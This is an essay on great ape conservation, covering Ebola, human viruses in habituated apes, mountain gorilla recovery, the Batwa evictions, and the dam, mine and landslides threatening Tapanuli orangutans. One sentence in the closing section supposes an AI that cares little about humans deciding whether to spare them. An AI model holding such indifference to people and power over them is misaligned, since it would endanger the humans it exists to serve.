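There is no sign that researchers or tourists brought Ebola to the apes. The virus's natural host is still unknown, although tests between 1979 and 2025 found infection in 61 of about 360 mammal species, according to Mongabay's *As human Ebola cases climb in DRC, critically endangered gorillas* (2026). Among the gorillas at Lossi, the virus apparently spread from one group to the next. Transmission between apes and people has mostly been from apes to people, who caught the virus by handling or eating infected animals.

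Hunting made the losses from Ebola more serious. Hunters had already reduced ape numbers near roads and cities, so the healthiest populations were in remote forest, where Ebola did the most damage. Either threat alone would have left large refuges. Hunting can also prevent a recovery, because the survivors are too few to withstand any extra deaths. Strindberg and colleagues found no clear recovery in the affected areas generally, but at sites with effective patrols, numbers had begun to grow 10 to 20 years after an outbreak.

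The Conversation's *Chimps and gorillas desperately need Ebola vaccine too* suggests that forest clearance might also have brought infected animals into closer contact with apes. This can't explain the ape losses in Minkébé, which was one of the least disturbed forests in Gabon.

### Why nobody has vaccinated the apes

A vaccine might have prevented some of these deaths. Several Ebola vaccines work in humans or laboratory animals, but nobody has carried out a vaccination programme for wild apes, partly because it is hard to prove that a vaccine protects them. Researchers have given one to captive chimpanzees, and it appeared safe and produced an immune response, but they did not then expose the animals to the live virus, which could have killed them. Many European countries ban or tightly restrict medical research on great apes, and laboratories in the United States have since ended invasive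 research on chimpanzees.

Delivering a vaccine is even harder. Most western lowland gorillas have never become used to people and flee before anyone can get close enough to dart them. Hiding the vaccine in food would avoid approaching them, but other animals might eat it, and nobody could be sure that each gorilla had swallowed a full dose. The natural host is unknown, so it is also hard to predict where the next outbreak will start and decide which of several hundred thousand apes to vaccinate first.

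Safety is a further objection to vaccination. The Great Apes Survival Partnership (GRASP), an alliance of governments and conservation groups, published a comment by the veterinarian Siv Aina Leendertz that vaccination is possibly the most promising way to control Ebola in apes, but warned in the same publication that even a crisis like the West African epidemic of 2014–15 would not justify skipping safety checks. A vaccine that made a few apes ill would be serious because apes breed so slowly, especially as most of those vaccinated might never have been exposed to the virus. *Ebola in great apes* (Leendertz, Wich and colleagues, 2016) reviewed these questions. According to *Apes lack Ebola protection, scientists warn*, the IUCN acknowledged in its plan for the region that reaching free-ranging apes might be technically difficult even with an effective vaccine.

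These are good reasons for caution, but they aren't equally strong everywhere. In the Virunga mountains, about 70 percent of the gorillas are used to people, according to *Projecting the impact of an ebola virus outbreak on endangered mountain gorillas*, and veterinarians already treat them in the forest. Vaccinating those gorillas would be far easier than vaccinating those in northern Congo. But people had no method they could have used in time to protect most of the apes that Ebola has killed.

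### Colds caught from people

Apes that are used to people face a different danger, which is infection with human viruses. Researchers and tour guides visit such groups daily for months or years until the animals stop running away. The groups are then easier to study and protect, and tourism brings in jobs and money. But the visitors bring viruses that cause at most a cold in most human adults, and apes are similar enough to humans to catch them.

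Scientists first found proof of this at Taï. In May 1999 all 32 members of one chimpanzee community began coughing and sneezing, and six died. At the 1 percent growth rate used earlier for an undisturbed population, a community would need about twenty years to replace the six. Two other communities there had six more outbreaks by 2009. In each outbreak at least 62 percent of the chimpanzees fell ill, and four caused deaths.

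Samples from the dead animals contained common human viruses, including respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which most children catch in their first years. The virus usually made the animals vulnerable to a second, bacterial infection, often *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, which killed them. Later genetic work showed that the viruses needed no mutations to infect chimpanzees or to spread among them. Immunity also fades, so surviving one outbreak doesn't protect a community permanently.

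Kibale National Park in Uganda has had similar outbreaks. In 2013, a rhinovirus, a type of virus that causes many common colds, killed several chimpanzees. Around the end of 2016, two neighbouring chimpanzee communities had outbreaks of different human viruses at the same time. The worse outbreak killed about one in eight chimpanzees in its community.

Some outbreaks have causes other than human contact. At Taï, a form of anthrax that lives in the rainforest accounts for close to 40 percent of mammal deaths and also threatens the chimpanzees. Mpox, which the chimpanzees probably caught from another animal, broke out among them three times in 2017 and 2018 and killed one. Researchers could tell these diseases apart only because they were there to collect samples, with a veterinarian on site almost all year.

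### RSV in the gorillas of the Sangha forests

The most recent report of this kind concerns western lowland gorillas on the border between the Central African Republic and the Republic of the Congo. Jochum, Singa-Niatou and colleagues (2026), in *Outbreaks of human respiratory syncytial virus in wild gorillas highlight the importance*, describe three outbreaks in the second half of 2019:

| Gorilla group | Country | Ill | Died | Virus |
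|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayele | Central African Republic | 8 of 11 | 0 | RSV A |
| Kingo | Republic of the Congo | 9 of 12 | 0 | RSV B |
| Loya | Republic of the Congo | 5 of 6 | 0 | RSV B |

All 22 sick gorillas had recovered by the end of December. It is unclear why none died when so many chimpanzees had at Taï. They may have escaped the bacterial infections that made the earlier outbreaks lethal, but the researchers tested only droppings and could not examine the gorillas' lungs. The outbreak was still dangerous, because a group of western lowland gorillas usually depends on one adult male and breaks up if he dies.

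The gorillas had both RSV A and RSV B, which are distinct types, so people must have infected them at least twice. The researchers had first suspected that one virus had spread to all three groups, because staff often travelled between the sites. A third introduction is likely, because the Loya group lived about 30 kilometres from the Kingo group and nobody saw the groups meet any others. The researchers had no samples from local people to compare, so they could not identify who passed on the virus. They detected it in only eight of 33 samples of droppings, and the samples may have missed other infections.

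Precautions have become much stricter since the first outbreaks at Taï. Staff there spend five days in quarantine in a separate camp before going near the chimpanzees. They also wear masks, keep their distance, get vaccinated and take human faeces out of the forest. These rules became the basis of IUCN guidelines for other sites. After the 2019 outbreaks and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the Sangha sites enforced masks more strictly, increased the minimum distance from 7 metres to at least 10, and added quarantine and rapid tests.

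The COVID-19 pandemic was a rough test of such measures. Many staff and visitors at ape sites caught the disease, and infections in zoo gorillas showed that the species is susceptible. Yet Jochum and colleagues know of no outbreak among wild apes that are used to people. The collapse of tourism for part of that time must have helped, but staff kept visiting the apes throughout.

Turning away anyone who coughs will not keep out every infection. In villages around Kibale, the viruses that had made chimpanzees ill commonly made children ill too, while adults often carried them without symptoms. A tracker who feels well can therefore pass a child's cold to a group of gorillas. Infections in the villages rose when schools reopened, so stricter testing of staff at those times could prevent some outbreaks. Vaccinating more people nearby against RSV might prevent others and would also protect the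 villagers.

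## Mountain gorillas: recovery under intensive protection

More than half of all mountain gorillas see people every day, which exposes them to the infections that have killed chimpanzees elsewhere. Yet their numbers in the Virunga volcanoes have more than doubled since the early 1980s.

Mountain gorillas live in two isolated forests. One covers the Virunga Massif, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) meet. The other consists of Bwindi Impenetrable National Park in Uganda and the small Sarambwe reserve across the border in the DRC. Together the forests cover about 790 square kilometres, roughly the land area of New York City, and farms surround both.

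### The counts since 1971

| Year | Virunga Massif | Bwindi |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 275 | |
| 1981 | 254 | |
| 1989 | 320 | |
| 2003 | 380 | |
| 2010 | 458 counted, 480 with corrections | |
| 2011 | | 400 |
| 2015–16 | 604 counted, 639–669 estimated | |
| 2018 | | 459 |

The first four figures come from *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011), which attributes the decline in the 1970s to habitat destruction and poaching. People did not traditionally eat mountain gorillas, but some gorillas died in snares that poachers set for antelope, and others died when people captured infants to sell as pets.

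The low point is uncertain. Mongabay's *East Africa's mountain gorilla population now numbers more than 1000* (2018) puts it at 242 in 1981 rather than 254. *Virunga 2015-2016 Surveys* (Hickey, Granjon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the early surveyors also searched a much smaller area than later ones. But the increase since then is far too large for better searching to explain all of it, because staff now know most of the Virunga gorillas individually.

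The evidence of growth in Bwindi is weaker. The geneticist Katerina Guschanski points out that surveyors made two full sweeps of the forest in 2018, but only one full sweep and a disjointed second search in 2011. In 2018 they found 33 groups that were not used to people, but only 14 of them in both sweeps. Surveyors had therefore probably missed groups in earlier counts, and some of the 59 extra gorillas may have been there all along.

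The usual figure for the whole subspecies, 1,063, is the sum of the last two counts:

604 + 459 = 1,063

According to allAfrica, Ugandan officials announced in October 2026 that the population had "risen to" this number, although the Virunga count included in it was ten years old. The officials also put the population at about 300 in 1990, which can't be right because the Virungas alone had 320 gorillas in 1989.

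A new Bwindi census began in May 2025, and the organisers promised results in 2026, according to *Landmark census of great apes in Bwindi, Uganda launched* (2025) from the International Gorilla Conservation Programme (IGCP), a coalition of conservation groups. The results were still not out at the end of September 2026. An official told Xinhua that preliminary data showed growth, but gave no number.

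### How fast the Virunga gorillas are increasing

The growth rate depends on which figure for 2010 is used. From 480 gorillas in 2010 to 604 in 2016, the yearly rate is

(604 ÷ 480)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 3.9 percent

The 480, however, includes 22 gorillas that researchers added to allow for undetected infants and incomplete DNA results, and they made no such addition in 2016. Starting from the 458 they counted gives 4.7 percent, the rate that Hickey and colleagues report. But they warn that surveyors searched nearly twice as hard in 2015–16 as in 2010, so part of the increase may be gorillas that the 2010 teams missed.

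*Estimating abundance and growth rates in a wild mountain gorilla population* (Granjon, Robbins and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this. Staff monitored 418 gorillas daily, so these needed no estimate. Teams made two sweeps to find the others, walking lines about 500 metres apart, following fresh trails to the gorillas' nests and collecting dung, from which geneticists identified each animal. The first sweep found 130 unmonitored gorillas and the second found 134. Together they found 186 different animals, so 78 were found in both.

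Of the 134 gorillas in the second sweep, then, the first had found 78, or 58 percent. If it found the same share of all unmonitored gorillas, their total number was

130 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 223

This simple calculation comes very close to the lower of Granjon and colleagues' two estimates, 221 and 251. In 2010, teams made a single sweep and found 106 unmonitored gorillas. If they also found 58 percent of the unmonitored gorillas that year, there were about 182. Adding the monitored ones gives 534 gorillas in 2010 and 641 in 2016, or growth of about 3 percent a year. The researchers' fuller models gave the same rate, which is probably the best of the three growth rates.

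Nearly all of this growth came from the monitored gorillas. By these figures, the number of unmonitored gorillas rose by about 41, but 39 gorillas had joined them from monitored groups and only two had moved the other way. Excluding this migration, monitored gorillas increased by 4.4 percent a year. The two estimates for unmonitored gorillas were 0.5 and 1.1 percent a year, too close to zero to show that their numbers were increasing.

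### Two levels of protection in the same forest

Robbins and colleagues had already found a larger difference over a longer period, from 1967 to 2008. All the Virunga gorillas benefited from ranger patrols and law enforcement. In habituated groups, which are accustomed to people, staff also watched the gorillas daily and vets treated them in the forest. The researchers call these additional measures "extreme conservation".

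The number of habituated gorillas rose from 30 to 339, but 122 were added because staff habituated more groups. After allowing for this and for gorillas that moved between groups, Robbins and colleagues calculated that habituated gorillas had increased by 4.1 percent a year and unhabituated ones had declined by 0.7 percent. At those rates, the habituated population would double in 17 years and the unhabituated one would halve in about a century.

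The researchers then tested other explanations for the gap. Chance was unlikely to explain it, since the growth rate varied by only about 0.4 percentage points across 1,000 simulations of the habituated population. Food did not seem to explain it either. Some groups had about fifteen times as much food per square metre as others, but their females did not clearly breed more successfully. The gorillas also had no natural predators.

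That left the effects of people. The researchers recalculated the growth rate of the habituated gorillas with certain deaths removed or added:

| Case | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| What happened | 4.1% |
| If people had killed none of them (26 deaths removed) | 4.6% |
| If none had died of respiratory disease (16 removed) | 4.5% |
| If all those treated for snare wounds had died (42 added) | 3.4% |
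| If all those treated for respiratory disease had died (42 added) | 3.4% |
| If all those treated for any condition had died (112 added) | 2.2% |

Veterinary care could therefore account for at most

(4.1 − 2.2) ÷ (4.1 + 0.7) ≈ 40 percent

of the gap. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every treated gorilla would otherwise have died. Vets generally intervene only when a condition looks life-threatening, but some of these gorillas would surely have recovered unaided. In a second model, the benefit of treatment was only about half as large if half of the patients would have survived without it.

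Robbins and colleagues attribute the other 60 percent or more mainly to better protection from poachers. They reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other causes, so it is less certain than the veterinary part. Habituated groups were not chosen at random and may have lived in safer parts of the forest to begin with. Surveyors also missed some unhabituated gorillas, though this affects the trend only if the share they missed changed over time. Still, the gap appeared in all five intervals between censuses and again in 2010–16. Daily protection very likely helped, but its exact share is unclear.

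Patrols alone may also have done much to slow the decline. A loss of 0.7 percent a year is small compared with about 4 percent among Grauer's gorillas since the 1990s. But the patrols were not enough to make the population grow, even though the Virungas had far more of them than most protected areas.

### What the protection consists of

In 2011 the Virungas had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over twenty times the global average. That comes to at least 225 people, or roughly one for every two gorillas. They patrolled the whole forest and removed more than 1,500 snares a year. A separate team stayed with each habituated group throughout the day, which made it harder for poachers to approach and let staff quickly notice a gorilla limping or coughing.

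All but one of the 42 gorillas the vets treated for snare wounds survived, as did 36 of the 42 they treated for respiratory disease.

Protection hasn't stopped poaching. Hickey and colleagues report that illegal activity had not declined since 2010. During the 2015–16 survey, teams destroyed 384 snares and found a dead gorilla in one. Most of the snares were set for antelope, but they still kill gorillas.

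Protecting other apes this intensively would be very hard. Guarding the whole range of Grauer's gorillas as densely as the Virungas would take nearly 10,000 staff, whereas the Itombwe reserve has 40. Western lowland gorillas live across a far larger area. Robbins and colleagues accept that extreme conservation mostly suits small populations of ground-living animals that are easy to find. They also advise leaving some groups unhabituated, partly because gorillas that have lost their fear of people can be easier to infect or shoot.

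### Who pays for it

Tourists pay for much of the protection, and charities for much of the rest. Charities are particularly important during wars, when tourists stay away. In 2008 nearly 20,000 people visited habituated gorillas in Rwanda and brought its park service about $8 million.

Uganda now earns much more than that. *Bwindi communities reap benefits from gorilla tourism* (Ahimbisibwe, 2026) reports that gorilla tourism in Bwindi and in Mgahinga, Uganda's part of the Virungas, brought in 110 billion shillings in the financial year 2025/26. That is about $31 million, or about $67,000 for each gorilla in the last Bwindi count, at the exchange rate implied by the national figures in *Uganda Steps Up European Tourism Campaign With Familiarisation Trip* (allAfrica, 2026).

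The wildlife authority passes part of its income to nearby communities for local projects and businesses. In 2024/25 this came to 2.97 billion shillings, or about $825,000. The two parks earned 142 billion shillings from all tourism that year, so the communities' share was only about 2 percent. About 650 local people also belong to associations of porters and other workers who serve tourists, and others work in lodges or sell crafts.

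This income gives many people a reason to keep the gorillas alive, and it seems to have helped even during the wars of the 1990s and early 2000s. Soldiers and refugees occupied land in and around the parks, yet the Virunga population grew from 320 to 380 between 1989 and 2003. Robbins and colleagues think the gorillas escaped worse losses partly because all sides recognised the value of tourism and local people didn't eat gorillas. Militias still shot 15 of the 26 habituated gorillas killed by people between 1967 and 2008.

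But the income depends on foreigners' willingness to travel. Gorilla tourism revenue in Bwindi and Mgahinga fell by more than a fifth in 2023/24, to 86 billion shillings, and took two years to recover. A wildlife official blamed part of the parks' overall decline in revenue on foreign governments' travel warnings. In October 2026 Uganda cut the price of a permit for international tourists from $800 to $600, according to allAfrica's *UWA Cuts Gorilla Tracking Fees to $600 for International Tourists*. It will need a third more of these tourists to earn the same from their permits.

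More visitors also increase the risk of infection and the pressure on guides to deliver a good encounter. An assessment covering Uganda and Rwanda found weak enforcement of the visiting rules, unregulated tipping and attempts to herd gorillas towards places convenient for tourists, according to allAfrica's *Gorilla Tourism At Risk As Report Urges Stricter Tracking Rules*. The assessment drew on 250 respondents, including tourists, tour operators and park managers, so it is better evidence of how people behave around the gorillas than of the gorillas' health. Tourism makes the gorillas safer from poachers but gives them less control over where they go and whom they meet.

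### A growing population in a forest that cannot grow

If the Virunga gorillas had kept increasing by 3 percent a year after 2016, there would now be more than 850 of them in the same 450 square kilometres. They have almost nowhere else to go, since up to 820 people per square kilometre live around the forest. Rwanda plans to enlarge Volcanoes National Park, its part of the Virungas, but this would move thousands of families off their farms.

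The Virunga population has already passed an earlier estimate of how many gorillas the forest could support, according to Petrželková, Uwamahoro and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas*. Robbins and colleagues had found no clear sign of competition for food in their data up to 2008, so that estimate may have been too low. But there are other signs of crowding. Between two of the volcanoes, Karisimbi and Visoke, three large groups split into many smaller ones after 2006. The density of groups there and the rate at which they met both tripled. Small groups often have only one adult male, and their infants are at greater risk from outside males.

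Crowding may also spread parasites. Since 2013, vets have diagnosed several cases of severe stomach inflammation in the Virungas, mostly in the area where the groups had split. In Bwindi, many gorillas have lost weight, and vets have given worming drugs to more than ten severely ill animals. Petrželková, Samaš and colleagues (2022), in *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif*, examined droppings from the 2015–16 survey and found more worm eggs where gorillas lived closer together. They suggest that worms may partly limit the population at high densities. This remains a hypothesis because they counted eggs, not deaths, and gorillas in cold, wet places at high elevations also had more worms.

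Two small populations are also vulnerable to a single disaster, such as an epidemic or a war. M23 rebels have controlled large parts of Virunga National Park in the DRC since early 2025, which has led to more poaching and deforestation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reintroduced Grauer's gorilla is raising baby in Central African national park* (2026). Guschanski says low genetic diversity may make mountain gorillas more susceptible to new diseases.

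This helps explain why mountain gorillas scored only 25 percent for recovery in the IUCN's Green Status assessment. The assessors class them as Largely Depleted, one step better than Grauer's gorillas. According to Senckenberg, the recent gains could quickly reverse without continued protection. Robbins and colleagues found that the gorillas that received only patrols were declining, which supports that warning.

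### Other apes that have increased

When the Virunga results came out in 2018, WWF described mountain gorillas as the only great ape believed to be increasing. That may be true of whole subspecies, but some smaller populations of other apes have grown too. Nest counts in the highlands of Kahuzi-Biega suggest that as protection improved between 2000 and 2014, Grauer's gorillas there increased by about 2.8 percent a year, close to the rate in the Virungas. Ape populations at some well-patrolled sites in western equatorial Africa have also begun to recover from Ebola.

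Chimpanzees share part of Bwindi with the gorillas, and surveyors recently counted 426 of them, according to The Independent's *426 chimpanzees share habitat with mountain gorillas*. This was the first dedicated count, so nobody can say whether protecting the gorillas has helped the chimpanzees.

### The eviction of the Batwa

The Indigenous Batwa, whom the Congolese authorities expelled from Kahuzi-Biega, also used to hunt and gather in the forests where mountain gorillas live. Uganda turned Bwindi and Mgahinga into national parks in 1991 and evicted the Batwa. Most received no land or compensation, and many became squatters or labourers on other people's farms. Rwanda had also removed Batwa from its part of the Virungas. In 2021 Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled in favour of a group of Batwa who had sued over the evictions, and sent the case to the High Court to decide what the government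 owed them.

The gorillas' recovery probably did not require the evictions. Petrželková and colleagues cite earlier research that found little or no growth in Bwindi's gorilla population before 2009, eighteen years after the Batwa had to leave. In the Virungas, the clearest gains came from daily guarding and veterinary care. Turning the forests into parks probably helped the gorillas by keeping out loggers and farmers who might have cleared the trees. But the government could have kept loggers and farmers out without expelling people who had lived there for generations, or could at least have given those people land elsewhere.

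The Batwa have therefore borne much of the hardship of a recovery that mainly benefits others. Tourists pay hundreds of dollars to spend an hour with gorillas in forests where the Batwa can no longer live. Outside Bwindi, a local organisation now plants trees for medicine, timber and firewood so that people have less reason to enter the park, and members of the Batwa help choose the species, according to ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026).

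## Tapanuli orangutans: why an inexpensive rescue can fail

The Tapanuli orangutan is the rarest great ape species. Scientists classed it as a Sumatran orangutan until 2017, when they recognised it as a separate species. Fewer than 800 remain, nearly all in the Batang Toru forest of North Sumatra, Indonesia. The Virungas had even fewer mountain gorillas in 1981, and that population has since recovered. The primatologist Serge Wich cites this recovery in Inside Climate News' *The World’s Rarest Great Ape Is Worse Off Than We Thought* as a reason to think that the orangutans could recover too. The orangutans live in a country at peace, in only about 1,000 square kilometres of forest, and protecting them would cost very little by global standards. Yet the Indonesian government is hurrying to open a large dam in the middle of their range.

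### How many there were before the storm

Hadi, Siregar and colleagues, in *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans*, report the first systematic survey of the whole forest. Between 2021 and 2023, teams walked 57 kilometres of transects there and found 330 nests, from which the researchers estimated 716 orangutans (95 percent confidence interval 645 to 792). Roads and farms divide the animals into three populations:

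| Part of the forest | Estimated orangutans | 1 percent of them | Share in strictly protected forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Block | 514 | 5.1 | 0% |
| East Block | 159 | 1.6 | 30% |
| South Block | 43 | 0.4 | 53% |

The third column matters because earlier research indicates that the species will die out if it keeps losing more than an extra 1 percent of its population, about seven animals, each year (cited in Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues, 2026, *Extreme rainfall further endangers the world's rarest great ape*). In the South Block, one extra death every two years would already be too many.

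An earlier estimate put the population at 767 orangutans, but the difference doesn't prove a decline. The researchers told Mongabay in *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20 despite slower forest* (2026) that the earlier work did not survey Batang Toru as thoroughly.

Both totals could be much too high. As on Borneo, they depend on how long nests last, and Hadi and colleagues generally used 143 to 245 days for forest like this. An earlier study in Batang Toru found that nests lasted about 500 days. If that is true of the whole forest, the same number of nests means fewer than half as many orangutans. The researchers kept the shorter times to compare their results with older surveys.

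DNA from droppings has confirmed that some Tapanuli orangutans live in the Lumut peat forest, according to The Star's *Scientists discover critically endangered Tapanuli orangutans in new North Sumatra location* (2025). The forest is 32 kilometres from Batang Toru, and a journalist photographed a mother and infant there in September 2025, according to Mongabay's *Journalism and science work together to expand the known range of a*. But surveyors had found only 22 nests, so the group is probably small.

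### What the landslides did

In late November 2025, Cyclone Senyar caused floods and landslides that killed at least 1,200 people in northern Sumatra. The West Block had 564 millimetres of rain in six days. Meijaard and colleagues compared satellite images from before and after the storm and found about 50,000 scars where landslides or floods had removed the forest. The scars covered about 8,300 hectares, or 11.7 percent of the block. People had cleared less forest than that in the whole Batang Toru landscape between 2000 and 2023.

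The researchers then laid the map of scars over a map of orangutan density and estimated that about 58 orangutans, with a range of 18 to 120, had been living in the destroyed areas. They assume that all of them died, because the slides were fast and several would have hit a female's home range of 500 to 850 hectares at nearly the same time.

This estimate is a worst case for deaths in the landslides themselves. Some orangutans may have escaped, and news media reported only one dead, though mud would have buried most bodies. But the estimate leaves out any orangutans that starved afterwards, and the landslide scars will provide almost no food for at least five to ten years. Nobody has yet done a ground survey to count the survivors.

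Subtracting the central estimate of 58 deaths from the population of 716 leaves 658 orangutans, the number that two environmental groups gave in October, according to The Jakarta Post's *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk* (2026). The full range of possible deaths would leave 596 to 698. The central estimate equals the number of extra deaths the species can bear over eight years. Even if the population grew by 1 percent a year from now on, it would take more than eight years to recover.

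People also contributed to the storm. Meijaard and colleagues cite a rapid analysis estimating that global warming had made extreme rainfall in the region 9 to 50 percent more intense. Natural climate cycles added another 5 to 13 percent. No one can say how many of the landslides would have happened in a cooler climate. Most of the people whose emissions contributed to them live far from Sumatra and have never heard of Batang Toru.

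### The dam

The Batang Toru hydropower plant will have a capacity of 510 megawatts and cost 21.6 trillion rupiah, about $1.3 billion, according to JawaPos' *Atasi Krisis Listrik Sumatera, ESDM Percepat Pembangunan PLTA Batang Toru* (2026). Chinese state-owned companies finance and build the plant, and they own it together with the Indonesian government, which has a minority stake. If the plant ran at half capacity on average and sold electricity at 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour, it would earn about $156 million a year.

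Sumatra does need the electricity. Its reserve of generating capacity is only about 4 percent, and the deputy energy minister said 15 to 20 percent would be ideal (JawaPos, *Sumatera Masih Punya Cadangan Listrik 4 Persen*). The storm also brought down five transmission towers, which the government gives as a reason for speeding up the dam (Karyza, 2026, *Batang Toru hydropower plant fast-tracked to stabilize Sumatra’s fragile grid*).

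The dam's reservoir is small, but the dam threatens the orangutans mainly because it lies where the three blocks meet. Its roads and power lines break up the forest there, and orangutans avoid crossing open ground. If the East and South Blocks are permanently cut off from the West Block, the population in each of the two may be too small to last, however well people protect the trees.

### The gold mine

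The Martabe gold mine belongs to Agincourt Resources, part of the Indonesian conglomerate Astra International. The mine's target when it reopened was 60,000 ounces of gold, according to the text of JawaPos' *Tambang Emas Martabe Bakal Beroperasi lagi Pertengahan Mei 2026* (2026), though the headline gives ten times as much, probably by mistake. At $4,000 an ounce, 60,000 ounces would bring in $240 million before costs.

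A small part of this money stays nearby. In 2026 the company spent about $310,000 on scholarships for 341 pupils and students from South Tapanuli, the district around the mine, according to Medan Bisnis' *Sembilan Tahun Berturut, Agincourt Resources Salurkan Rp5,29 Miliar Beasiswa Martabe Prestasi 2026* (2026). The mine also provides jobs, and it laid off workers when it closed after the storm.

### The farms

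Small farms and small-scale logging have destroyed much more of the forest than the dam and the mine have. Infobae's *La razón por la que el orangután de Tapanuli es considerado el* (2026) describes a study in *Biological Conservation* by Rachakonda Sreekar and colleagues that attributes the loss of 7,659 hectares between 2000 and 2023 to the causes below. The last row is the remainder.

| Cause | Hectares lost | Share |
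|---|---|---|
| Permanent farming | 3,939 | 51% |
| Logging | 1,467 | 19% |
| Temporary crops | 1,371 | 18% |
| Mining and energy | 486 | 6% |
| Other | 396 | 5% |

But the large projects may have caused much more clearing than the table suggests. Yearly forest loss rose from about 177 hectares to about 502 after 2012, when work on the projects began. To estimate how much forest would have disappeared anyway, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other species-rich areas of Sumatra that resembled Batang Toru. Batang Toru lost 3,472 hectares more than this comparison predicted, about seven times the area that mining and energy cleared directly.

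New roads and more people looking for land could explain the gap, as they do around logging concessions on Borneo. But the method can't separate the projects' effect from that of anything else that changed in Batang Toru at the same time, so 3,472 hectares is only a rough estimate of it.

The law protects this forest less than it seems to. Hadi and colleagues report that 88 percent of Tapanuli orangutans live in some kind of protected forest, but only 9.5 percent live in parks and reserves with strict protection. Most of the protected forest is "protection forest", a category meant mainly to safeguard water and soil. In the West Block, 65 percent of recent clearing was on land outside the official forest estate, where no forest protection applies.

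### How the permits survived

After the storm, the government stopped work at the mine and the dam. On 19 January 2026, President Prabowo Subianto decided to revoke the permits of 28 companies that a government task force accused of damaging forests and breaking forest-use rules. Agincourt said it had learned of the decision from the news and had received no official notice, according to Okezone's *Izin Tambang Emas Dicabut Prabowo, Agincourt Resources Buka Suara* (2026).

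The energy ministry objected that Agincourt could take the state to international arbitration and that investors would lose trust in government contracts. The task force replied that the companies had done measurable damage. The two sides agreed that both companies could keep their licences if they paid fines and restoration costs, as The Jakarta Post describes in *Martabe compromise* (2026). Agincourt's fine was 200.9 billion rupiah ($11.84 million). The dam company's fine was almost the same, which was less than 1 percent of the cost of the dam. Neither ministry responsible for the mine had ever issued a decree to revoke its permits.

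In March the government lifted its sanctions on the dam and approved the mine's reopening. The mine's owners aimed to restart in mid-May, but the mine had not fully recovered by late July.

Sources disagree about whether the dam project was still halted in the summer. An official of Mighty Earth, a conservation group, told Inside Climate News that the halt imposed after the storm still applied, though satellite images showed the dam nearly complete. Government officials were by then describing the project as cleared to continue and almost 90 percent finished, according to Sumut Pos' *Wamen ESDM Tinjau PLTA Batang Toru, Progres Hampir 90 Persen* (2026). On 9 October, officials agreed to fill the reservoir once the dam met all technical requirements. In mid-November, the plan was still for the dam to begin operating by the end of 2026, according to Harian Jogja's *PLTA Batang Toru Rp21,6 Triliun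 Ditargetkan Beroperasi 2026* (2026).

The forestry ministry says it is "taking into consideration" the research on storm deaths, according to Mongabay's *Climate fueled landslides killed an estimated 58 Tapanuli orangutans study finds* (2026). It has also promised a conservation strategy, which conservationists have been requesting for years. Panut Hadisiswoyo, who founded a Sumatran orangutan charity, told Inside Climate News that he did not know what the promised "strengthening" of protection meant.

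### What it costs to protect apes

The most thorough study of spending on orangutan conservation is a 2022 evaluation led by the statistician Truly Santika. It estimated that governments, charities, companies and communities spent about $1 billion between 2000 and 2019. Habitat protection, patrols and public outreach did the most per dollar to maintain orangutan numbers, though the returns varied by region.

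The money did not stop the decline. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans over much the same period, and Hadi and colleagues estimate that Sumatran orangutans declined by 19.5 percent between 2011 and 2023. The money may have slowed the decline. The Sumatran loss comes to 1.8 percent a year, compared with 2 to 3 percent on Borneo, and yearly forest loss in the Sumatran ranges fell by a third after 2016.

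One billion dollars over twenty years is $50 million a year. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so the share is

50 million ÷ 120 trillion ≈ 0.00004 percent

or about 40 cents in every million dollars. If the other great apes together received three times as much as the orangutans, the total would still be less than two dollars in every million.

A generous estimate of the need can start from the Virungas, which had about 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres. The ranges of all great apes together cover very roughly 3 million square kilometres, so guarding them as densely would take 1.5 million people. At $10,000 a year each for pay and equipment, that comes to

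1.5 million × $10,000 = $15 billion

This is about 0.0125 percent of world output, or less than two dollars a year for each person on Earth. Many apes would need far fewer guards than this. But the sum covers only guards and leaves out what people would lose if they didn't farm, mine or build in the forest.

By the same standard, Batang Toru would need about 500 guards, costing some $5 million a year. The fines on the dam and the mine alone would pay for these guards for more than four years.

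Actual funding is much smaller and depends on a few donors. In fiscal year 2019, the Arcus Foundation, a private charity, and the United States Fish and Wildlife Service together gave about $18 million for ape conservation and research, according to *A Severe Lack of Evidence Limits Effective Conservation of the World's Primates*. In 2025 the US government closed its aid agency, USAID, and suspended many grants for conservation abroad. It is unclear how much money ape projects have lost in total, or how much of that money other donors have replaced. The cuts were part of a general reduction in foreign aid and were not based on whether the projects worked.

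### Why people don't pay so small a price

If humanity could save the apes for such a small share of its income, and many people would like it to, their continuing decline needs an explanation. That explanation also matters for whether an AI that cared only a little about humans would spare them.

There is good evidence that conservationists could spend their money better. *A Severe Lack of Evidence* found that fewer than 1 percent of primate studies had tested whether a conservation measure worked. Wilson, Meijaard and colleagues (2014), in *Conservation Strategies for Orangutans*, calculated that returning a captive or displaced orangutan to the wild cost about twelve times as much as protecting one in its forest, and was worth the money only over very short periods. Donors may like rescues because they can see the animal they have saved. But better evidence would not have moved the dam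 at Batang Toru, where researchers broadly agree that the orangutans need their remaining forest and the connections between its three blocks.

Weak government is a better explanation in some places than in others. In eastern Congo, rangers cannot reach many of the gorillas. In northern Sumatra, people cleared more than 13,000 hectares of strictly protected orangutan forest between 2011 and 2023. Hadi and colleagues also cite records of 517 crimes involving orangutans on Sumatra from 2007 to 2019. About half were killings, and the authorities probably detected fewer than one in ten of all such crimes. Yet the Indonesian state managed to get a billion-dollar dam almost finished in remote mountains. It also barred Wich, who had opposed the dam, from working in its national parks. At Batang Toru, the state seems to lack the will to protect the orangutans more than the power.

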